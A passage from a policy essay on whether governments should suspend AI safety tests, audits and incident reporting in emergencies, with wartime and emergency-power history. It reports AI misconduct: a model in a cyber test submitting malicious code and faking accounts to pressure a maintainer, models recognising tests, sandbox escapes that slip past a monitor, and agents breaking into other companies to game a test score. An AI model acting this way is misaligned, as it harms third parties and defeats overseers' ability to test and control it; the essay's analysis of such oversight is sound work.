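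Britain provides firmer evidence that a government can produce its own knowledge. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in the UK's science department, tests models before and after release and works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. In April, AISI had only just seen a model defeat a small, weakly defended network.

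Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released it. Four days is a short wait even in an emergency, but AISI could work that fast only because it had already built the test network.

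Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the limits of the result. AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore shows a large jump in ability, but not that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company. An official could easily cite the headline result as proof of an immediate danger, but because AISI published the test conditions, a reviewer can see how much the test supports that claim.

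AISI also depended on OpenAI to supply an unreleased model without its safeguards, and the company had seen warning signs first. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that its preliminary tests could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's definition of that level includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

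American officials may know as much as AISI does, but outsiders have less chance of checking. Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified test of models' hacking ability, and officials told the US testing centre in June to stop reporting publicly on its assessments. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a developer could train a model to pass a published test and an attacker could learn from the methods. But if the criteria stay classified, a state regulator or an independent scientist cannot point out a setup error or a badly chosen threshold.

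Government testers can also underestimate a risk. AISI used to deliberately allow internet access in its cyber tests, and in July 2026 it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had misused that access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. It published an incident report within days and changed how it secures its tests. Other testers could learn from this, but they might not have heard about it if a rule had suspended incident reporting.

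### Tests that models recognise

Even a skilled tester now struggles to interpret a good result, because AI models often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being evaluated. This figure comes from one test of one model, and it does not measure how often the model was sure or behaved differently as a result.

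Anthropic tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal states, and a second AI system scored each transcript. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how, or how much, the behaviour changed. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of this awareness.

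When a model suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence than its bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's July incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests it thinks nothing is real. Good behaviour is harder to rely on, because the model might behave worse when it does not suspect a test.

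Monitoring models in use is also getting harder. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of AISI's findings, describes a test in which models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. An automated monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64 per cent of its total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

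If models can recognise when they are being tested, tests of how they choose to behave are less reliable, which gives some reason to suspend those tests. The same concern gives much less reason to suspend tests like Zero Energy, because a model that breaks into a hardened network has the ability to do so whatever it believes about the situation. Incident reports also become more valuable when behaviour tests are unreliable, because they can describe what models did in ordinary use.

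### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have started to let outside evaluators see more of what they know. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that outsiders can examine this material and publish their conclusions. Six METR staff have this access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require redactions.

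The first results show what such access can achieve. METR studied how much AI now speeds up Anthropic's own research. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic had told the public in August that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, with the caveat that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

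METR could compare the two versions, which no outsider could do with DeWitt's altered report in 1943. The versions differed in emphasis and caution, and nothing suggests that Anthropic falsified its figures, but the difference affected a safety judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

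The public saw much less of the evidence than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to reveal that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

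OpenAI announced similar arrangements in mid-November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, it is too close to the company, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote before METR published its November findings, which show that it was willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, but his point about authority still holds. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but METR lacks those examiners' legal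 powers and is inside the company because Anthropic agreed to it.

METR's evaluators would have no right to keep their access in a declared emergency, which would be a serious weakness. A government could end that access without suspending any law, by classifying the work METR was examining. A developer could also end it by deciding that outsiders were a security risk.

### If the reports stop

Officials also learn from incident reports and tests whether an emergency measure is working. Suppose a president lets developers skip safety tests for ninety days so that they can deploy new models against a cyberattack. To decide sensibly whether to renew the exemption, the president needs to know whether the untested models stopped attacks and whether they caused damage. If the same order suspended incident reporting, officials would lack much of the evidence that could justify ending the exemption.

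An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that, if the flaw exists, people have an 80 per cent chance of noticing it within ninety days when developers must report incidents. Without that requirement, the chance falls to 30 per cent, because people rely on victims, journalists and whatever companies volunteer. Assume there are no false alarms.

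| | With reporting | Without reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a flaw exists and nobody notices | 10% × 20% = 2% | 10% × 70% = 7% |
| Chance that nobody notices a flaw, including when there is none | 90% + 2% = 92% | 90% + 7% = 97% |
| Chance of a flaw, given that nobody has noticed one | 2 ÷ 92 = about 2.2% | 7 ÷ 97 = about 7.2% |

An unnoticed flaw is three and a half times as likely without reporting. If ten models each had these risks independently, the chance of at least one unnoticed flaw would be about 18 per cent with reporting and about 52 per cent without it.

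The last row matters most for the decision to renew. After ninety quiet days with reporting, officials could lower their estimate of the danger from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. Without reporting they could lower it only to about 7 per cent, so they would have learned little. Yet the chance that the public record showed no known flaw would be 97 per cent without reporting, compared with 92 per cent with it. An official could honestly cite that record as a sign that the exemption was safe.

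Suspending tests as well would further raise the chance of an unnoticed flaw. Suppose the tests would have led developers to fix a third of serious flaws. Without the tests, the chance of a serious flaw would be 15 per cent instead of 10, and the chance of an unnoticed one would be 15% × 70%, or 10.5 per cent. That is more than five times the figure with both checks in place.

The result depends heavily on how much reporting improves detection. If people would notice 75 per cent of flaws without reporting, the chance of an unnoticed flaw would rise only from 2 to 2.5 per cent, and a suspension that freed engineers to fight an attack might be justified. Nobody has measured these rates for AI. California's reporting law leaves out many near misses, so it may improve detection less than the example assumes. But Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed one, and the company noticed the gap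 only because it was preparing records for an outsider. This single case suggests that a company can find more evidence if it has to show that evidence to someone else.

### Could secret reports replace public ones?

A government could reply that it needs to stop only the publication of incident reports, which developers would send to a classified office until the emergency ended. This is a good answer to much of the argument above. If companies still had to look for incidents and write them up, detection in the example might stay close to 80 per cent. Publishing an unrepaired weakness during an attack could help the attacker. Companies might also be franker if competitors and people thinking of suing them could not read the reports.

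If the office reviewing the evidence answered to the official who had granted the exemption, any sign that the exemption was failing would go first to the person with the most reason to play it down. In the Anthropic case, a judge learned how slim the government's record was only because a lawsuit forced officials to produce it.

Secrecy would also shut out people who find things that officials and developers miss, like the researchers who uncovered the RubyGems attack. Several companies might have the same fault in their testing environments, but a classified report about one would not prompt the others to look for it. The office could send them a warning without the sensitive details, but someone would have to decide that this was worth the risk.

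METR's work at Anthropic suggests how to reduce the loss. A reviewer with full access who is outside the official's chain of command could publish a conclusion about whether the exemption was working and say how much that conclusion relied on secret evidence. The public would still have to trust the reviewer, and Gyges's objections to METR would apply to anyone the government could dismiss.

The reply also weakens the case for suspending incident reporting. If a secure office can receive the reports during an attack, developers do not need to stop writing them to protect secrecy.

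## Can a temporary suspension be undone?

The wartime argument also relies on emergency measures being temporary, though their effects can outlast them. A president can revoke an order with a signature, but that does not return a farm that a family had to sell or recall an AI model that a developer has published.

### What remained after the exclusion ended

Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066 on 19 February 1942, and the army announced the end of the mass exclusion of Japanese Americans on 17 December 1944. The exclusion was temporary, but it lasted longer than officials thought necessary. *Personal Justice Denied* (1983), the report of the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, found that the War Department's most senior officials had concluded by the spring of 1943 that military needs no longer justified the exclusion. A recommendation to end it reached the president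 at a Cabinet meeting in May 1944, but the government waited until after the November election. The commission found no plausible security reason for the delay, which kept most of the people in the camps for eighteen months after the officials had reached their conclusion.

The order lost its force when the government formally declared hostilities over on 31 December 1946, but the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* records that no president gave notice that it had lapsed until Gerald Ford did in February 1976.

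Lifting the exclusion let people who still had homes return to them. An analysis for the commission estimated that, in 1945 dollars, Japanese Americans lost between $108 million and $164 million in income, and between $41 million and $206 million in property that the government never paid for. The estimated total was between $810 million and $2 billion in 1983 dollars, not counting lost schooling and job training.

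Other estimates differ widely. Densho (2017), an organisation that preserves the history of the removal, gives a range of $1 billion to $3 billion, not adjusted for inflation, and says nobody can be certain. It also reports that a figure of $400 million, quoted for decades, had no basis. Mike Masaoka, who was lobbying for compensation, later admitted that he had made it up during his testimony to Congress.

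Congress first tried to repay people in 1948. It let them claim for lost property but not for lost income or suffering, and it demanded elaborate proof from families who had left in a hurry. The government paid about $37 million. In 1983 the commission proposed $20,000 for each survivor, and in August 1988 President Ronald Reagan signed the Civil Liberties Act, which promised that sum and an apology. NCRR's *Working with the Office of Redress Administration (ORA), 1988 to 1998* recounts that survivors then had to campaign again because Congress had not appropriated the money. The first payments came in October 1990, almost 46 years after the army announced the end of the exclusion.

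The government eventually paid 82,264 people, according to the Densho Encyclopedia, for a total of about $1.65 billion. That total is within the commission's range for economic losses, but the payments did not restore what each person had lost. Someone who had lost a business received the same amount as someone who had been a small child in 1942, and people who died before Reagan signed the act received nothing. The commission wrote that "History cannot be undone" and described any payment as an expression of regret.

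### What an AI suspension could leave behind

Suppose a government lets AI developers skip safety tests, security audits and incident reports for ninety days, and then restores every rule on schedule. Some effects of the suspension would be easy to reverse and others impossible.

Open weights are model weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model's weights to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network, and copies kept circulating despite Meta's takedown requests. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw after publication can delete its own download page, but it cannot repair or disable the copies on other people's computers. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards.

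This permanence can be useful, since a hospital that runs its own copy does not depend on a supplier that might withdraw the model. The danger from a published model may also shrink over time, for example if engineers repair the software flaws it is good at exploiting. Those repairs could be expensive, and the work would fall mostly on people who had no part in the decision to publish.

Theft of a model's weights during a lapse in security audits would be almost as hard to reverse. A thief may keep the weights secret, so fewer people could misuse them than if the developer had published them. But even if the police arrested the thief, the developer could not be sure that the police had found every copy. Any copy they missed would keep working, whatever the developer did to its own.

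Companies can usually remove a model they have built into a critical system, given time and money. Hegseth gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase out Claude. An electricity company in the same position might have to buy a substitute, test it, and retrain staff who had stopped doing the work by hand. It would also have to check the code the model had written and the settings it had changed. This would cost much less if the company had kept its old system working. If the model had already caused a fatal blackout, removing it would prevent another but would not undo the deaths.

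Restoring a testing rule can reverse the competitive pressure among American developers, because it slows them all at once and none has to fear that a domestic rival will keep skipping tests. It can't do the same abroad, because the rule would not bind foreign developers. If they had rushed to match the faster American pace, which is uncertain, they would keep the models and expertise they had gained. Slowing them down again would take an international agreement and a way to verify compliance.

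Staff could write the missing incident reports later, but only if developers had kept their logs. Storing logs for ninety days is a small burden compared with the others involved. A late report could still help investigators, though it would not warn anyone in time.

### How long emergencies last

Ninety days may also be optimistic. When Congress wrote the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 1977, a House committee described emergencies as "by their nature rare and brief". *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, from the Congressional Research Service, found that emergencies declared under that act had lasted nearly nine years on average by January 2024. It also found that no emergency under the National Emergencies Act had ended without the president's assent.

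The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Between 47 and 53 were still in force, depending on whether one counts related orders separately. Other counts vary for similar reasons. The Conference Board's *Policy Backgrounder* gave 52 in June 2025, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives 48. President Jimmy Carter declared the oldest one still in force, over Iran, in November 1979.

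The median age of the emergencies in force was about eight to eleven years, again depending on the count. The 38 that had ended or lapsed had a median length of about three years. Either figure alone is misleading, because long emergencies are overrepresented among those still in force and short ones among those that have ended. A fairer measure uses all 56 emergencies declared before mid-2016, since each has had time to reach its tenth anniversary. Of these, 34 lasted at least ten years.

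Most of these emergencies, however, support sanctions against foreign governments, terrorists or criminals. A president may have good reason to keep sanctions while a hostile government remains in power, and few Americans feel their effects. A declaration can also outlast the measures taken under it. President Barack Obama ended the main provisions of an emergency concerning Iraq in 2014, but presidents have continued to renew the declaration.

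Domestic emergencies on the list have varied much more in length. The suspension of construction wage rules after Hurricane Katrina lasted eight weeks. It is the closest case on the list to an AI exemption, because it released companies from a duty that protected other people. The COVID-19 emergency lasted about three years. The emergency that President George W. Bush declared three days after the September 11 attacks was still in force almost 25 years later.

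Katrina suggests that a suspension is more likely to be short when it covers a limited area and the people it harms notice at once. Construction workers could see the effect on their pay. People who depend on AI safety tests might not know that a developer had skipped one, so they would be less likely to push to restore the rule.

### Do emergency powers ratchet upwards?

Critics of deference often compare emergency powers to a ratchet, a device that turns in only one direction. On this theory, the executive gains power in each emergency and gives back only part of it afterwards, so it starts the next emergency with more power than it had at the start of the previous one.

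In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule deny that executive power works like a ratchet, rising in emergencies but not falling afterward. They argue that nobody has identified a mechanism that would produce this pattern. They also ask why people would agree to emergency measures if they could foresee that the measures would become permanent. The presidency has grown more powerful over the long run, but they think changes in technology and population explain this better than a series of emergencies. They add that individual rights have also expanded, which a ratchet theory of government power would not predict.

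In a later exchange with the law professor Mark Tushnet, Posner and Vermeule offered another explanation for why security measures outlast an attack. September 11 showed that better security could save thousands of lives rather than hundreds, so people who then accepted tighter rules may have reweighed the benefits and drawbacks. If so, keeping the rules afterwards would be a sensible response to new information.

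Abraham Lincoln made a similar prediction during the Civil War. He thought his suspension of habeas corpus was no more likely to become permanent than a man who took emetics during an illness was to keep taking them after he recovered. Habeas corpus did return after the war.

A suspension made under a declared emergency could plausibly be hard to undo. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) calls emergency powers "easy to trigger and hard to unwind". A president can declare an emergency alone, but Congress can seldom end one over a veto. Congress has also been inattentive. President Truman's Korean War emergency remained in force well into the Vietnam War, and in 1973 a Senate committee discovered that three others were also in effect, one dating from 1933. Members of Congress had apparently been unaware of these, according to the Congressional Research Service.

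This mechanism works only while presidents want to keep the power. Joe Biden ended Trump's emergency at the Mexican border on his first day in office, and Trump reinstated it on the first day of his second term. Each change took only the president's signature, so executive power can shrink when the presidency changes hands, though it may soon grow again.

Presidents' recent use of emergency powers looks more like a sudden break than a gradual rise after each crisis. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, found surprisingly little abuse of these powers before 2019, apart from some uses of the economic powers act. Presidents had declared only five emergencies that did not rely on that act, all in response to sudden events. Diamond reports that Trump, in the first year of his second term, issued about as many emergency orders outside the act as any recent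 predecessor had in an entire presidency. Diamond's data cover orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency", so they measure how often presidents use the word as well as how much power they take.

Posner and Vermeule are therefore right that emergency powers do not automatically accumulate. But powers that earlier presidents used sparingly remained available to a president who chose to use them more freely, which is close to the danger Jackson described in *Korematsu*. For AI oversight, the more practical worry is that companies and officials would get used to working without a rule. A testing agency might lose its staff during a long suspension, and developers might argue that nothing had gone wrong. The government would then have to rebuild the system before oversight could resume.

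### What is it worth to wait?

Officials should take any permanent effects into account before they suspend a rule. Two papers published in 1974 explain how. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether a government should develop a stretch of wild land when nobody yet knew how valuable the wilderness would be. Development could not be undone, whereas preserving the land would let the government develop it later. Arrow and Fisher showed that the expected benefits of development must therefore exceed the expected costs by enough to make up for losing the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the value of that chance "option value".

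Claude Henry independently reached a similar result. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose irreversible projects too often, because the average leaves out what they could gain by waiting to learn more.

Both results depend on learning something that could change the decision. If officials would release a model whatever a test showed, waiting for the test has no option value. Waiting can also do permanent harm. In 1942, holding loyalty hearings before removing anyone would have left the government free to remove people later and saved many families from selling their property. But if a spy had helped the enemy sink a ship during the hearings, the crew's deaths would have been irreversible.

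An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh two permanent losses against each other. Suppose hackers are attacking hospitals and an untested AI model could help to defend them. Officials can suspend the testing rule and let the developer publish the weights today, so that every hospital can run its own copy. Or they can wait ten days for a test. Measure all benefits and harms in the same units, and assume the following:

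- There is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a serious flaw.
- From the eleventh day on, the model would prevent 60 units of damage, whether or not it is flawed.
- If it is flawed, publishing it causes 200 units of permanent harm.
- Waiting allows L units of damage during the first ten days that the model would have prevented. This loss is permanent too, because some of it consists of patients' deaths.
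- The test finds every serious flaw and raises no false alarms.

| | If the model is sound (90%) | If it is flawed (10%) | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish now | L + 60 | L + 60 − 200 | L + 40 |
| Test first, publish only if sound | 60 | 0 | 54 |

An official who compared publishing now with never publishing would publish, because L + 40 is greater than zero. Henry described this mistake. Testing first is better than publishing now if L is below 14. Above 14, the damage during the delay outweighs the value of the test, and officials should publish at once. This threshold is the option value of waiting. It equals the chance of a flaw multiplied by the difference between the harm the flaw would do and the later benefit of the model: 10% × (200 − 60) = 14.

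Whether officials should publish now or wait for a test can depend on how long the test takes. If the attack does two units of preventable damage a day, a ten-day test would allow 20 units and officials should publish now. A test of four days, the time AISI spent on GPT-6.2 Astra, would allow only 8, and waiting would be better. But this assumes the shorter test is just as good. If it caught only half of all serious flaws, the option value would fall by half and even four days would be too long.

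Security officials, testers and developers would each have only part of the evidence for these numbers, and an official who supplied all the numbers could get almost any answer. Lowering the chance of a flaw from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, for example, would lower the break-even point from 14 units to 1.4.

The result also depends on how officials release the model. If the model ran on the developer's own servers, the developer could switch it off when a flaw appeared, which might reduce the harm from 200 units to 80. The break-even point would then be 2 units. If the delay caused 5 units of harm, officials should wait for the test before letting the developer publish the weights, but they could reasonably give hospitals access through the developer's servers immediately.

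## In which AI emergencies would lifting rules help?

In the hospital example, the right decision depended partly on how many days a safety test would take. A government might also call an escape by an AI system from its developer's control, a shortage of chips or a race with another country an AI emergency. What other AI rules delay, and for how long, would be different in each of these emergencies and in an attack on hospitals.

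### How long the rules take

The voluntary federal review can keep a new model from trusted partners for up to 30 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the administration dropped an earlier 90-day version after companies complained of overregulation. The developer can work on its next model during the review and, because the review is voluntary, can end it early without an emergency order.

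State incident reports are due within 24 hours to 15 days, depending on the state and the danger, but developers can keep working in the meantime. Writing the reports takes staff time, which could matter on the first day of an attack if the engineers who understand the incident are also trying to stop it.

The rule most likely to slow AI development is still a proposal. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he also suggested letting the government block training or releases. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). The wait covers only research meant to make future models more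 capable, so a hospital could use a new model for defence from the first day.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of waiting periods using a forecasting model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Each delay is longer than the wait itself, presumably because developers would have to wait again after each new AI model. The delay is limited because they could continue their research with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

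### Four emergencies

| Emergency | Rule that might slow the response | Likely delay | Would lifting it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large AI-enabled attack | Federal review before trusted partners receive a model | Up to 30 days | Perhaps, if the model is sound |
| An AI system outside its developer's control | None that slows a shutdown | None | No, and it could do harm |
| A shortage of chips or power | Almost no AI oversight rule | Close to none | Very little |
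| A war, or a rival state close to a decisive lead | The federal review, and Amodei's wait if Congress enacted it | Up to 30 days for the review; about four months for a 60-day wait, in one forecast | It depends on the size of the lead and the danger of going faster |

During a large attack, the review could keep a useful model from trusted partners who need it, including companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials might reasonably shorten the review if the damage was mounting and the model was probably sound. But the developer's own caution may be a bigger obstacle. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, to selected partners. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes how federal agencies and companies scrambled to get it. Anthropic set that limit itself, so suspending government rules would not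 have gotten them the model any sooner. Suspending incident reports would probably help the attackers, because a report about one break-in can help officials warn the next target. If engineers were too busy to write a full report, the state could accept a short notice and give them more time for the details.

When developers lose control of an AI system, the urgent tasks are to shut it down, find out where it has been and warn anyone it has harmed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a locked test environment and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI did not need an exemption to pause its own training in response. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the pause.

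Information from other companies also mattered in that case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* recounts how Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had found and contained an autonomous agent in its systems. Five days later, Hugging Face and OpenAI jointly disclosed which models were responsible. The institute had run exercises in 2025 in which a leading AI company lost control of a system, and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. Suspending reporting would make that lag worse.

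Officials might still want to use an untested model to hunt for the model that had escaped. This would be riskier than using an untested model against human hackers, because two models from the same developer might share the fault that caused the escape. A government might also need new emergency powers, such as the power to order a data centre to shut down. Because those powers would restrain developers, the government would not need to suspend any oversight to use them.

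A shortage of chips or electricity has little to do with AI safety rules. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, recommends that Congress make sure the country has enough electrical capacity and that companies can build data centres there. Suspending incident reports would not add to that capacity. Safety tests do use some computing power, which a developer might want for customers in a severe shortage. But some limits on AI development could free up chips. IFP's proposal for slowing the riskiest automated research would give developers a reason to move computing power to other uses, including running existing models for the public. During a shortage, a hospital might benefit more from access to those models than from a faster start on the next one.

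In a war, the armed forces could use a new model as soon as a developer supplied it and their own testers were satisfied. Neither the voluntary review nor the state reporting laws would prevent this, so suspending them would help the armed forces little. The speed premise is strongest when a rival state is close to a decisive lead, one so large that other countries could no longer catch up or defend themselves. Every month of research might matter then, and a legally required wait between models could delay it by several months.

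### The argument for racing

The argument for lifting rules begins with the risk that a hostile government could develop far more capable AI first, which might give it military and economic power that nobody could later take back. AI helps to build better AI, so a small lead could grow quickly. American rules bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so a rule that delays American companies by a month could let China gain a month on them.

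Officials who make this argument have influenced policy. CSIS thinks the change from 90 to 30 days was probably a compromise between officials worried about cyberattacks and others who sympathised with the industry's fear that regulation would threaten the American lead over China.

Some of the companies asking for stricter rules agree that losing the lead in AI would be dangerous. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the countries that lead can shape the rules for AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to slow development without losing the lead.

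Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the race argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence before the end of the decade, in a project comparable to the Manhattan Project. He wanted AI companies to protect their secrets much more tightly from Chinese spies, and he wanted the United States to have a comfortable lead so that it would have time to make its systems safe. His argument therefore supported more government control of developers and gave no reason to suspend security audits. By late 2026 the government was still relying mainly on private companies and voluntary reviews.

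David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, has a different objection to Amodei's November plan. He called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the plan would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. He had earlier argued that AI companies did not need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He also suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown and "becoming a panic" (CBS News, 2026, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

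His point about fixed costs is a good reason to exempt small developers whether or not there is an emergency. It is a weaker objection to California's law, since the state can seek penalties only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. AI safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download and modify them.

Sacks is also right that a company can slow down by itself, as Anthropic did by postponing the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial", given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone, which suggests that competition limits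 how far one company will go alone. Companies may also need the government's help to agree on a common pace. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some kinds of coordination between them would be legally difficult without it.

### How large is the lead?

Chan told a House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that China's best models lagged behind the American ones by "several months or more". Chinese developers also publish the strongest open-weight models, which are some months behind the leading American systems. These comparisons cover models that people outside the companies can use, so they might not show a large difference between the systems each side has kept private.

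The United States also leads in computing power. Chan testified that American data centres were reaching gigawatt scale and deploying hundreds of thousands of AI chips. By Chan's figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years. Chan attributed China's shortage of computing power to American export controls on chips and to a lack of capital.

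Gould and Bostock's estimate suggests that Amodei's proposal could use up much of a lead of several months. A delay of 126 days would take about 70 per cent of a six-month lead. If the lead were three months, China would move ahead by about five weeks, unless something slowed it down too. A supporter of the race argument could fairly say that this is too much to risk. The 30-day review, by contrast, delays release but not research, so suspending it would add little to the lead.

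*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply, which is that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can also hold China back in other ways. Amodei supports three bills in Congress for this purpose, including one on chip security. If stricter chip controls delayed China by four months, a 60-day wait might leave the lead roughly where it was. But if the controls failed, the wait would still reduce the lead.

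China may also be less committed to the race than people who make this argument assume. An article in Lawfare points out that more than 700 generative AI models had been through China's filing process by the end of 2025, and that this pre-release review had not stopped the industry from moving fast. When Washington allowed limited exports of the H200, an American chip better than those available in China, Beijing discouraged its AI companies from buying it, to support Chinese chipmakers. If Beijing were trying to build the best model as soon as possible, it would probably have taken the better chips. It may instead expect a long race and want to stop depending on American suppliers.

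### The case for slowing down

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if this ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories wanted the effort to be international, which could reduce the risk that one country would slow down while another raced ahead.

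IFP tested the three main claims of the letter, which by its count then had more than 1,300 signatories. It found some evidence for the first claim, that AI companies were close to automating their own research. It thought the other two, that this would be dangerous and that preparing to slow down was a good response, were harder to measure. There was limited evidence that automation had already made AI improve faster. Anthropic's own tests suggested a speed-up, but independent tests by Epoch AI, a research group, showed none as of August.

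Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a much stronger warning in lectures in Toronto in November. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happened on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He put the risk of a takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

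Christiano also estimated a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year. The two figures are compatible, since an AI system might have that ability and never use it. Both are one expert's judgement, and there is no record of past AI takeovers to check them against.

In an interview that Patel (2026) summarises in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano argued that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they could secure their models' weights and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligent system while American companies were still developing it, and those companies might then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. This is a serious problem for proposals to suspend security audits to win the race, because faster research does not protect a lead if a rival can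 steal the results. Anthropic's delay gives some idea of how much work security can take, since the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

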